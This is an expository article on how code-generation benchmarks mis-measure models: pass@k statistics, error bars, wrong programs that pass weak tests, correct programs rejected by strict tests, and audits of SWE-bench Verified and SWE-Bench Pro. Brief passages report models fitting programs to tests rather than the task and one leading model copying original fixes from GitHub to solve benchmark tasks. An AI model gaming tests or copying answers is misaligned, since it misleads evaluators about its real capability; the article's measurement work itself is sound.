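Its weakness is easy to show with a made-up task: decide whether a whole number is a perfect square. The suite tests the numbers 2, 3, 5, 8, 9, 12, 15, 20, 24 and 30, and a model answers with this program:

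```python
def is_square(n):
    return False
```

Only 9 is a perfect square, so the program passes nine of the ten tests without using its input. A model that passed 90% of the tests on every task would have a test case average of 90% but solve none of the tasks. It would still rank above a model that solved 70% of the tasks and failed every test on the others, which would average 70%.

The gap between the share of tests passed and the share of tasks solved can also be large for a current coding agent. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues ran Claude Code once on each of five tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects. On average it passed 80% of a task's hidden tests, but it resolved only one of the five tasks. Five tasks are too few to estimate either rate, but they show that the two can differ widely. Requiring a program to pass every test also means that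 one faulty test is enough to fail a correct program.

### Error bars and the number of tasks

A benchmark is a sample of the tasks its designers might have chosen, and another equally good sample would give a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. With one program per task, it is √(p(1−p)/N), where p is the pass rate and N the number of tasks. At a 50% pass rate, a score from 40 tasks has a standard error of 7.9 percentage points. When two such scores come from separate sets of 40 tasks, their errors combine, and the standard error of the difference is 11.2 points. By the usual 95% standard, chance is an unlikely explanation for a difference only if the difference exceeds about two standard errors.

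| Tasks in each set | Standard error of one score | Standard error of a difference | Gap needed at the 95% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.9 | 11.2 | 22 |
| 164 (as in HumanEval) | 3.9 | 5.5 | 11 |
| 612 (as in LiveCodeBench) | 2.0 | 2.9 | 6 |
| 5,000 (as in the APPS test set) | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2 |

All figures are in percentage points at a 50% pass rate. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks. Forty tasks is a realistic number, since LiveCodeBench's 612 problems cover 16 months, or about 40 a month.

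#### Why more programs per task help only so much

Sampling more programs per task measures the model's success rate on each task more precisely, but it doesn't reduce the error from the choice of tasks. Miller separates these two sources of error. If a model's success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the randomness of its answers accounts for two thirds of the variance in a single-attempt score and the choice of tasks for the other third. For 40 such tasks, the standard error falls from 7.9 points with one program per task to 5.0 with ten, and it can't fall below 4.6 however many programs are sampled.

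The floor depends on how much success rates vary across tasks. Model B above always passes or always fails a given task, so repeated attempts add no information and the error stays at 7.9 points. Model A has the same success rate on every task, so the choice of tasks makes no difference and enough sampling removes nearly all the error. Real models fall between these two cases.

A common mistake is to treat ten programs on each of 40 tasks as 400 independent results. In the example with evenly spread success rates, this mistake would give a standard error of 2.5 points instead of 5.0. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, avoids it by computing intervals from resampled whole tasks, each kept together with all its programs.

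A run at temperature 0 gives the same score every time, but that score still depends on which tasks are in the test. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions without any randomness, one getting 50 right and the other 52. The second model isn't reliably better, because a different 100 questions could easily reverse the order. The choice of tasks matters unless those particular tasks are the only ones anyone cares about.

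#### Comparing models on the same tasks

Testing two models on the same tasks makes the comparison between them more precise. The same tasks tend to be hard for both, so subtracting their results task by task, known as pairing, cancels much of the variation in difficulty. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, at a 50% pass rate, a difference must reach 11 points to pass the 95% threshold if the analyst ignores the pairing. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many programs per task lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging helps this much because most of the noise left after pairing usually comes from randomness in the models' answers.

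Pairing can't be used to compare one model's scores on old and new tasks, because the tasks are different. It also doesn't correct for the false positives that come from making many comparisons. Ten equally good models form 45 pairs, and at the 5% level about two of those pairs would seem to differ by chance. *evalci* adjusts its thresholds for this, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's paired method from two models to many.

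### Newer intervals, and the case for pass@k

The usual error bars are unreliable for small benchmarks. They assume that scores follow a bell curve, which approximates scores poorly when there are few tasks or when the score is close to 0 or 100%. In simulations with 100 questions by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 2025), intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. If a model solves all 40 tasks in a set, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the score has no uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula that handles extreme scores better. For 40 successes out of 40, the Wilson interval runs from 91% to 100%.

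*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing pass@k with a Bayesian estimate. The method treats every success rate as equally likely before seeing the results, so a task with c passes in n attempts gets an estimate of (c+1)/(n+2). This ranks models in the same order as pass@1 but also provides an uncertainty interval. The paper tested 11 models on four sets of contest mathematics problems. On two of the sets, the Bayesian ranking settled into its final order after about 44 and 27 attempts per problem, while the best versions of pass@k needed about 70 and 49.

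The comparison favors their method, however, because the "final order" is the ranking by average success over 80 attempts. A measure based on something other than average success will take longer to match that ranking. Their interval also accounts only for randomness in the answers. In one simulation with 30 questions, they needed 199 attempts per question to separate two models with success rates of 60.8% and 62.1%. That would establish which model is better on those 30 questions, but the other model could still do better on a different 30.

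The main defense of pass@k is that it shows which problems a model can solve at all. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), published some months before Hariri and colleagues' paper, uses it for this purpose and explicitly not to measure practical usefulness. It tests whether reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct answers, teaches models to solve new problems. An average success rate can't show this, because it also rises when a model becomes more consistent on problems it could already solve. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) still uses pass@k for much the same reason.

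Dragoi and colleagues object that with enough attempts a model can succeed by luck. On one set of probability problems with only 30 distinct answers, an ordinary model reached a pass@k of 1 after 8,192 attempts. Guessing a whole program that passes a good test suite is much harder than guessing one of 30 numbers, so the objection applies less to code. It is still a reason to keep k moderate, and *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests values between 2 and 32. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) instead reports scores for several values of k from 1 to 256, because training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256.

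Scorio, the software library that Hariri and colleagues released with their method, can also compute a Bayesian estimate and standard deviation for pass@k, so the lack of an interval is no longer a strong argument against that metric either.

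## Wrong programs that pass the tests

A false accept is a wrong program that passes every test in its suite. Because pass@k counts it as a success, false accepts can only raise a score. Researchers look for them by adding tests, reading accepted programs, and submitting those programs to a stricter judge. Their estimates range from about 2% of accepted programs to more than half, depending on the tests, the tasks and the model.

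### How wrong programs get through

Often the suite has no test for the case that the program gets wrong. HumanEval task 58 asks for the elements that two lists have in common, without repeats and in increasing order. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, show an answer from ChatGPT that works like this:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = list(set(l1) & set(l2))
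    shared.sort()
    return list(set(shared))
```

The function finds the shared elements and sorts them, but its last line turns the sorted list back into a set, and a Python set doesn't keep its elements in sorted order. The first three rows below are HumanEval tests, and Liu, Xia and colleagues added the last.

| Input lists | Required answer | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|
| `[4, 3, 2, 8]` and `[]` | `[]` | `[]` |
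| `[5, 3, 2, 8]` and `[3, 2]` | `[2, 3]` | `[2, 3]` |
| `[4, 3, 2, 8]` and `[3, 2, 4]` | `[2, 3, 4]` | `[2, 3, 4]` |
| `[6, 8, 1]` and `[6, 8, 1]` | `[1, 6, 8]` | `[8, 1, 6]` |

The program passes the original tests by luck. Python keeps a small set in eight slots numbered 0 to 7 and usually puts a small whole number in the slot that matches it. Numbers below 8 therefore come out in increasing order, but 8 wraps around to slot 0 and comes out first. In the three HumanEval tests, 8 is in the first list but never in the second, so the two lists never share it.

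Tests can also be too small to expose a slow algorithm. A program can solve the bank puzzle by adding up the operations from the start of the list again at every position. For the longest list in HumanEval's suite, which has eight entries, that takes 36 additions. For a list of 200,000 entries it takes 20 billion, far too many for a time limit of a few seconds. A contest that allowed such lists would reject the program only if one of its tests were long enough. Even contest organizers miss such cases. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that got full marks in the USA Computing Olympiad, although its running time grows with the square of the input size and it times out on a permitted input with 200,000 cows.

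A third cause is a mistake in the reference solution. HumanEval's solution to task 124, which checks whether a date is valid, contains the condition `month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30`. Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so the limit of 30 days applies to every month, and the function rejects December 31, 1999. No HumanEval test exposes this, so the reference solution is a false accept. If someone used it to produce the expected outputs for new tests, programs with the same mistake would pass and correct programs would fail.

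Some tasks have several right answers, so they need a checker, a small program that decides whether an output is acceptable. A checker that overlooks a requirement lets wrong outputs through. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) repaired the checkers for 1,000 such tasks, and the share of known wrong programs that the tests rejected rose from 82.1% to 84.0%. A model can also fit a program to the tests instead of the task, for instance if its training rewarded it for passing them.

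### How missed errors change a score

Suppose a suite accepts every correct program and rejects 80% of the wrong ones. Two models each write 100 programs.

| | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 80 | 20 |
| Wrong programs that pass | 4 | 16 |
| Measured score | 84% | 36% |
| Share of accepted programs that are wrong | 5% | 44% |

The suite misses a fifth of the wrong programs in both cases, but it barely changes the stronger model's score and nearly doubles the weaker one's. The gap between the models shrinks from 60 points to 48. (For the same reason, weak tests can inflate scores more on hard tasks than on easy ones.)

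Studies of false accepts report either the share of wrong programs that pass, which is 20% for both models here, or the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is 5% or 44%. The second figure depends heavily on how often the model writes wrong programs, so the two figures are not comparable.

### EvalPlus

Liu, Xia and colleagues built EvalPlus, a tool that adds tests to an existing benchmark, and used it to turn HumanEval into HumanEval+. For each task, they gave ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing inputs and asked for new inputs that would test difficult cases, which produced about 30 seed inputs per task. ChatGPT was good at writing inputs that met conditions such as "the text must be a palindrome", but it was too slow and expensive to use for thousands of inputs.

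EvalPlus therefore produces the rest by mutation. It picks an input at random, changes it slightly and adds the result to the pool, where a later round may change it again. It can raise or lower a number by one, or remove, repeat or replace an item in a list. It can also change the items themselves in the same way. This added about 1,000 inputs per task within an hour of computing.

Some mutated inputs are invalid for the task, such as a negative number for a function that expects a positive one. To filter them out, the researchers wrote input conditions for 83 of the 164 tasks.

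EvalPlus then runs the model's program and the reference solution on every input and compares the outputs. This works only if the reference is right, so the researchers rewrote all of HumanEval's reference solutions. They found 18 defects in the originals. Ten were logic errors, like the one in the date checker, five were mishandled edge cases and three made the solution too slow. EvalPlus also fails a program that takes more than four times as long as the reference on any input, though it always allows at least 200 milliseconds.

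HumanEval+ has 764 tests per task on average, about 80 times as many as HumanEval. Liu, Xia and colleagues tested 26 models on both. The table shows what share of the tasks five of these models each solved at temperature 0.

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 12.2 | 14% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 9.8 | 13% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% | 8.6 | 12% |
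| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% | 4.2 | 6% |
| InCoder-6.7B | 15.9% | 12.2% | 3.7 | 23% |

The best-known results of the paper are that pass@1 fell by up to 19.3% with sampled programs and by up to 23.1% at temperature 0. Both are relative falls. The 23.1% belongs to InCoder-6.7B, a small open model that went from 26 solved tasks to 20. No model lost anything like 19 percentage points. (The paper's table implies that the largest relative fall with sampling was slightly higher than stated, about 21%, for a smaller InCoder model.)

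GPT-4's score fell by the most points, because the added tests rejected 20 of its 145 accepted programs. With those tests included, GPT-4 failed 39 tasks. HumanEval's original tests had caught only 19 of those failures, compared with 138 of InCoder's 144. GPT-4's mistakes were evidently subtler, so the example above is wrong for these models in assuming that a suite misses the same share of every model's errors. As models improve, a suite that was adequate for earlier models may miss a growing share of errors.

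The stricter tests also changed how models ranked. At temperature 0, WizardCoder-CodeLlama tied with ChatGPT on HumanEval and Phind-CodeLlama was slightly behind, but both were ahead of ChatGPT on HumanEval+. Liu, Xia and colleagues conclude that weak tests had hidden that the two open models were better. The evidence for this is thin, since WizardCoder's lead on HumanEval+ is two tasks out of 164, well within the margin of chance. With sampled programs, WizardCoder was about eight points behind ChatGPT on both versions, and Phind was already ahead of ChatGPT on the original HumanEval.

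### The AlphaCode estimates

In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) presented AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, and CodeContests, the dataset of contest problems they assembled for it. To estimate false accepts, they picked 50 problems from each benchmark that a one-billion-parameter model had solved according to the tests, and read one accepted program for each problem.

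| Benchmark | Tests per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | not applicable |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, with extra tests | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

They made the extra tests by changing existing inputs, for example by adding one to a number or swapping two characters. They ran 30 correct human solutions on each new input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output. They also removed problems with fewer than five such tests, and problems whose tests all had the same expected output, because a program could pass those by always printing the same answer, such as "YES".

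The fall from 62% to 4% is too large to be explained by the small samples. Finding 31 wrong programs out of 50 is consistent with a true rate between 48% and 74%, and finding 2 out of 50 is consistent with a true rate between 1% and 14%. But this doesn't mean that 62% of a typical model's accepted programs are wrong. The model had a million attempts at each CodeContests problem, compared with 200 at each HumanEval task, and more attempts give a wrong program more chances to pass the tests. The model was also weak, so most of its programs were wrong.

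The extra tests were much less effective at catching slow programs. Even with them, 42% of the programs that Li, Choi and colleagues read were correct but too slow. Codeforces doesn't display tests longer than about 400 characters in full, so most of the available inputs were short, and making small changes to them didn't make them long. A set of 200 tests can therefore catch nearly all wrong outputs and still miss slow programs.

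### LiveCodeBench's tests against LeetCode's judge

In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked how well LiveCodeBench's generated tests catch wrong programs for LeetCode problems. They submitted model-written programs that had passed these tests to LeetCode, whose judge found errors in 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones. If a model passed LiveCodeBench's tests on half of the hard problems, and 40% of those programs were wrong, its true success rate would be 30%.

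This seems to conflict with the finding by Jain and colleagues that scores on LiveCodeBench stabilize at about 20 generated inputs per problem. But a stable score shows only that more inputs of the same kind would change little. Ma and colleagues give an approximate formula for this. Let p be the average chance that one test exposes a given wrong program, n the number of tests, and ρ the correlation between them, which is high if they tend to expose the same programs. The chance that the suite catches the program is then roughly

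1 − (1 − p)^m, where m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of independent tests that would be as useful as the n correlated ones. With p = 0.2, 20 tests catch 99% of wrong programs if they are uncorrelated, but 79% if their correlation is 0.1. At that correlation, raising n to 100 increases the detection rate to 87%. However many tests the benchmark adds, m can't exceed 10, so the detection rate can't exceed 89%.

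Real random inputs behave similarly. Ma and colleagues generated 100 random inputs per problem for AtCoder problems. These tests rejected 83% of wrong submissions by human contestants, and the rate had almost stopped rising by the hundredth input. The tests rejected every known wrong submission for only 22% of the problems.

### Do tests written by models miss human mistakes?

Ma and colleagues attribute the missed errors partly to having models write the tests. In their view, these tests target the kinds of mistakes that models make and overlook the same cases as the programs they check. When they had models write complete tests, with inputs and expected outputs, many were invalid. The valid ones generally rejected fewer than 60% of wrong human submissions. The models' own solutions also did much better on these tests than on AtCoder's official ones.

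Another analysis compared wrong programs by pattern of error. Model-written programs formed tight clusters, while human-written ones were spread widely. Test suites built mainly from model-generated data missed a much larger share of the bugs in human-written programs.

If a benchmark grades only models, it would not matter in itself that its tests miss human mistakes. The LeetCode check is stronger evidence here because every program in it came from a model, and many were still wrong. But it doesn't show why the tests missed those errors. LiveCodeBench's small number of test inputs could explain some of the missed errors, whoever wrote the tests.

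Ma and colleagues propose SAGA as a remedy, in which a model learns from human submissions. For each problem, the model studies ten correct solutions by different contestants and notes the boundary values and special cases they handle. It also studies pairs of submissions from the same contestant, a wrong one and the correct one that followed, to find inputs on which their outputs differ. The model then writes scripts that generate inputs and check that they obey the problem's rules, and a correct solution supplies the expected outputs.

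On 270 recent contest problems with 50 tests each, SAGA's test suites rejected 90.6% of wrong human submissions, against 81.1% for random inputs in the style of LiveCodeBench. They rejected every known wrong submission on 32.6% of the problems, against 16.7% for the random inputs. The comparison may favor SAGA, because it learns from wrong human submissions and is scored on the same kind. But a version that saw only correct solutions still rejected 88.0%, so most of the gain doesn't depend on learning from wrong submissions.

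SAGA's tests also caught more errors by models. On 101 AtCoder problems shared with LiveCodeBench, average pass@1 was 9.56% lower in relative terms with SAGA's tests than with LiveCodeBench's, and two Qwen models swapped places in the ranking. Even so, SAGA's test suites for about two thirds of the 270 problems accepted at least one known wrong program.

### Tests aimed at particular programs

On Codeforces and some other contest sites, contestants can "hack" an accepted program by reading it and finding a permitted input that breaks it. Shi and colleagues built an agent that automates this. It reads a wrong program that a benchmark has accepted, identifies a possible weakness, and writes code to generate an input that exploits it. The hack counts only if the input obeys the problem's rules, the reference solution handles it, and the target program fails.

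They compared several contest datasets on 2,000 problems, half of which have a single right output for each input. On that half, CodeContests' tests rejected 76% of known wrong programs. *CodeContests+* (2025) replaces those tests with the output of generator programs and checks that every input is permitted. Its tests rejected 86%. After the hacks, the figure was 96%. The 76% doesn't contradict the earlier estimate that 4% of accepted programs on CodeContests were wrong, because the 76% is a share of wrong programs, the 4% is a share of accepted programs, and the two estimates come from different problems and programs.

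Shi and colleagues also found that 29% of CodeContests' tests used inputs that the problem didn't permit, so agreement among 30 correct solutions evidently doesn't guarantee a valid test. Invalid inputs can make a suite appear stronger than it is, because wrong programs may fail on them for irrelevant reasons.

The hacks lowered recent models' scores modestly. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 83.3% to 81.6%, GPT-5-Mini from 78.4% to 76.7%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 78.6% to 76.5%. Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode off, fell the most, from 51.0% to 47.5%. Between 2% and 7% of these models' accepted programs were therefore wrong, a far smaller share than in the LeetCode check. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini switched order, but they were only 0.2 points apart both before and after.

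Human experts can write targeted tests too. For *AetherCode* (2025), 67 competitive programmers wrote tests to catch wrong solutions the researchers had collected, and a second team, whose members each had at least three ICPC gold medals, reviewed their work. Other benchmarks avoid writing tests by using a contest site's own judge. *CodeElo* (2025) submits programs to Codeforces, and *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), which calls good tests "notoriously hard" to construct, relies on Codeforces and a similar site, QOJ.

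Passing a contest's own tests still doesn't prove that a program is correct. Deng and colleagues used 1,046 programs that had passed the standard tests on UOJ, a Chinese contest site, before users found inputs that made them fail. Claude Opus 4.8 found such an input for 67% of the programs in a single attempt. Current models could therefore supply many of the tests that organizers missed, although a program may still be wrong when a model finds no failing input.

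Adding tests can also cause correct programs to be rejected. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), generated tests reduced false accepts on 120 of 257 problems, but on 134 of the 257 they also lowered the pass rate of solutions labeled as correct. Some of those solutions had hidden bugs that the new tests exposed, but in other cases the new tests were invalid.

### Coverage and mutation score

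Programmers commonly use code coverage, the share of a program that the tests execute, to judge whether a test suite is good enough. Statement coverage counts lines, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision, so an `if` needs one test where its condition is true and another where it is false. Mutation testing is more demanding. A tool makes many copies of a correct program, each with one small deliberate error such as `<=` in place of `<`, and the mutation score is the share of these mutants that the tests detect.

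A weak test suite can have perfect coverage and a perfect mutation score. HumanEval's six tests for the bank puzzle execute every line of the reference solution and both outcomes of its condition. They also detect obvious mutants such as `total <= 0`, because one test brings the balance to exactly zero. But they accept the wrong program with `total == -1`. Coverage measures only whether code ran, and a mutation tool checks only for the kinds of errors it is built to introduce.

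Liu, Xia and colleagues measured the effect on GPT-4's programs with three reduced versions of HumanEval+, all of which kept the original HumanEval tests. The first was the smallest suite they could find with the same branch coverage as HumanEval+, and the second was the smallest they could find with the same mutation score. The third had enough tests to reject every wrong program written by the other models. The last column below is calculated from GPT-4's scores with each suite.

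| Suite keeps | Tests per task | GPT-4's false accepts caught, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Branch coverage | 11.3 | 4 |
| Mutants detected | 11.4 | 9 |
| Other models' wrong programs detected | 13.8 | 16 |
| All three | 16.1 | 17 |

Selecting tests by the real wrong programs they caught worked best. With about 14 tests per task, the third suite caught most of the wrong programs that 764 tests per task caught.

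Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, studied newer models, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They generated 233,300 programs for tasks from four Python benchmarks, using both the original task descriptions and deliberately defective ones, and found 73,785 faulty programs. They discarded the faults that were easy to find, then kept only the hardest to find for each task and model, which left 6,066. For each of these, they repeatedly drew tests at random from a model-written pool and added a test to the suite only if it raised the suite's score on the chosen measure. They stopped when the suite scored as high as the whole pool.

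| Measure the suite maximizes | Faults triggered |
|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 32.9% |
| Branch coverage | 38.9% |
| Mutation score | 32.2% |

A test triggers a fault if the faulty program gives a different output from the reference solution. To detect the fault, the test must also contain the right expected output. The suites detected only 1% to 2% of faults because the expected outputs, which a model wrote, were usually wrong. Most benchmarks take their expected outputs from a reference solution, so this detection rate mostly doesn't apply to them. The trigger rate is more relevant, and suites with the highest available coverage or mutation score failed to trigger about two thirds of the hard faults. Only the hardest faults were chosen, and the share missed among ordinary errors would be much lower.

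*CodeAssay* adds a more direct check. Before its release, a reviewer who hadn't written the tasks tried to construct wrong programs that would pass the tests, and succeeded for 59 of the 138 suites in the first batch. The researchers then strengthened the tests, raising the number of assertions in the surviving tasks from 814 to 1,242. Of the 170 verdicts that changed after the audit, 83 went from pass to fail, about 5% of all previously accepted programs. (The other 87 went from fail to pass, because the audit also removed unfair tests.)

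The released suites cover 98.5% of statements, but their mutation score is 82.6%, and the hidden tests that decide the grade detect only 74.8% of mutants. Some surviving mutants may be impossible to detect because they behave exactly like the original program. The researchers didn't exclude these mutants, so both scores are lower bounds. Repository-level benchmarks can have lower coverage, as SWE-Bench Pro's tests do. Neither coverage nor mutation score reveals a faulty reference solution. *VeriContest* removes this source of error by taking its expected outputs from programs with a machine-checked proof of correctness. The proof covers only the reference solution, so the verdict on a model's program still depends on the suite's inputs, about 246 per problem.

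## Correct programs that fail the tests

A false reject is a correct program that fails its test suite. It lowers a model's score and is harder to prove than a false accept. Aggarwal and Hu point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) that one wrong program that passes is enough to expose a weak suite, but a program that fails may be wrong. To confirm a false reject, someone has to read the task and decide whether the program does what the task requires.

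On puzzle benchmarks, a correct program can fail because the reference solution is wrong or a test input is invalid. It can also fail because the tests accept only some of the right answers, require a strict output format or set a tight time limit.

### Tasks with several valid answers

A task might give a program a whole number n of at least 2 and ask it to print two positive whole numbers that add up to n. For n = 10 there are nine right answers, from `1 9` to `9 1`. If the test suite stores only `1 9`, a program that splits the number in half and prints `5 5` is marked wrong. It would fail on almost every other input too if the stored answers all follow the same pattern, 1 and n − 1.

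Many contest problems have several valid outputs. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of the validation problems in CodeContests do. They counted a problem if, on at least one test, correct human solutions printed five or more different outputs, or if two different outputs each came from more than one solution. *CodeElo* gives a similar figure, 30 out of 100 randomly chosen problems.

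CodeContests accepts only one output per test, the one that most human solutions printed, even when other outputs are also correct. Li, Choi and colleagues acknowledge that this can make scores too low. Accepting any output that a human solution had printed rejected correct programs less often but let through significantly more wrong ones.

Contest sites judge such tasks with a checker. For the made-up task, it could look like this:

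```python
def check(n, output):
    parts = output.split()
    if len(parts) != 2 or not all(p.isdecimal() for p in parts):
        return False
    a, b = int(parts[0]), int(parts[1])
    return a > 0 and b > 0 and a + b == n
```

This accepts all nine answers for n = 10. Without `a > 0 and b > 0`, it would also accept `0 10`, which is wrong.

Checkers for real contest problems are harder to write. *CodeContests+* has a language model decide whether a problem has several valid answers. For problems with one valid answer, the model picks a ready-made checker, such as one for whole numbers or yes/no answers. For the others, it writes its own. Most of the errors occur in these custom checkers, and the error is usually that a correct answer is rejected.

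LiveCodeBench, by Jain and colleagues, avoids the need for checkers by excluding problems whose statements contain keywords that suggest several correct answers or an interactive task. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) also excludes every problem that needs a checker. Excluding these problems takes little effort and prevents most of these false rejects, though a keyword search will miss some unusual wordings. But the score then covers few or no tasks that ask for any arrangement meeting certain conditions, which are common in contests. *CodeElo* keeps them because it submits programs to Codeforces, which has its own checkers.

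### Output format and time limits

Python computes 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004, so an exact comparison with 0.3 would fail a correct program. The CodeContests harness treats numbers as equal if they differ by less than 0.00001, and it ignores capitalization and spacing. Li, Choi and colleagues read through accepted programs and found no wrong ones that had passed because of this leniency.

A correct program can miss a time limit on a slow machine, and a harness that runs many programs at once can slow each of them considerably. EvalPlus bases its limit on the running time of the reference solution, which helps if the reference solution and the tested program run on the same machine.

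A correct program can also time out because of the language it is written in. Python can take tens of times as long as C++ to run a simple loop, so a method that takes 0.2 seconds in C++ may miss a two-second limit in Python. This is a false reject only if no Python program could meet the limit; otherwise, the program really is too slow. The verdict is a timeout in both cases, so these false rejects are hard to count.

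### Requirements that the task never states

*Relic* (2026) distinguishes hidden test inputs, which are fair, from hidden requirements, which are not. If a task asks for a program that reads JSON and CSV files, the tests may include a JSON file that the model has never seen, but they shouldn't include a YAML file. MBPP imposes a hidden requirement when its prompts omit the function names that its tests call.

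The best recent evidence comes from repository-level benchmarks, which give a model a whole software project and a bug report or feature request. The tests come from the change that the project's developers originally made. Developers write these tests to confirm that their own change works, so the tests may reject a different change that works equally well.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. These were the tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found material faults in 82 (59.4%). In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests enforced implementation details the description didn't mention. In 26 (18.8%), the tests checked for features the description didn't request. The other seven (5.1%) had miscellaneous faults.

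One task concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. The bug report is a request for it to read type hints, the notes in code that give a variable's type. The developers' fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name but the bug report doesn't mention. A model can make pyreverse read type hints correctly without a function of that name, but then the import fails and none of the tests in the file run.

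Another task comes from a change that fixed three problems with `nthroot_mod`, a function in the mathematics library SymPy. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

An unstated requirement can be as small as whether a function returns or prints its result. In a case from *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a program's help text omitted one of its options. A trial fix made the help text display the option correctly, but it scored zero because the test expected the function to return the text, while the original function printed it.

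The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to SWE-bench Verified as a whole, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that a strong model had trouble with. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, and the 362 tasks outside the audit may contain more. The selection also made the audit unlikely to find tests that were too lenient, since models tend to pass those. An earlier screening had missed the faults in the 82 tasks, even though three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks to choose the benchmark's 500.

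#### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks and adds written requirements and interface descriptions to the original reports. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited that benchmark. An automated filter picked out 286 suspect tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgment, finding 200 broken. In parallel, five engineers reviewed each suspect task and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

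Two later studies examined the same 731 tasks. Aggarwal and Hu asked two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, whether every reasonable correct fix would pass the tests, and flagged a task only if both answered no. On a separate set of tasks that earlier evidence had classified, this method flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) had engineers repair the benchmark.

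| Source | Share of the 731 tasks | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | 27.4% | Broken for any reason |
| OpenAI, engineers | 34.1% | Broken for any reason |
| Aggarwal and Hu | 35% | Tests that would fail some reasonable fix |
| Dan and colleagues | 66% | Repaired or removed for any reason |
| Dan and colleagues | 19% | Repaired or removed mainly because of an unstated requirement |

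The 66% is so high partly because about half of those tasks had faults in the grading setup or the environment. For projects in the language Go, the harness ran the entire repository's tests, which caused timeouts and out-of-memory failures. For some small Python test files, it started up to 128 parallel processes and crashed before running any tests. In 16 tasks that Dan and colleagues removed, a model had to pass every test in a file, so a correct fix could fail because of an unrelated test that fails at random.

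### Why models pass "broken" tasks

If all 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified were impossible to pass, no model could score above 83.6%. The best score at the time of OpenAI's audit, 80.9%, was close to that limit. But the limit isn't strict, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. OpenAI suspects that training on some of the tasks had helped.

Broken tasks don't impose a hard ceiling on SWE-Bench Pro scores, because models can pass some of them. The best models scored 80.3%, or about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only about 512 are sound, so these models must have passed at least 75 broken tasks, about a third of the broken ones, even if they solved every sound one.

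OpenAI also counts a task as broken if its tests check too little of the requested feature, so that an incomplete fix can pass. OpenAI's engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and its agents chose it in 4.1%.

Models can also satisfy an unstated requirement by guessing. Aggarwal and Hu's two judges flagged four tasks that human reviewers had considered fine and that nearly all of the leading submissions solve. One requires an exact error message, and another requires a list in a particular order. The submissions evidently tend to match the original developers' choices. Strict tests still make tasks much harder, though seldom impossible for every model. Across SWE-bench Verified, the 30 best submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks, against 88% of the rest.

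Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied the original fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked its access to the site, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

### Repairing the test or the description

Researchers can repair a task with an unstated requirement by loosening the test or stating the requirement. In a case from *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a test required a program to convert text to a different internal representation, which the description didn't ask for. Three fixes written by Claude Opus failed, but all three passed after the researchers removed the requirement.

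Aggarwal and Hu did this on a larger scale. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests for flagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified, then retested 2,186 failed fixes from the 30 best submissions. They kept a loosened test only if the unrepaired code still failed it and the original fix and the submissions that had passed before still passed. With the loosened tests, 61% of the failed fixes passed.

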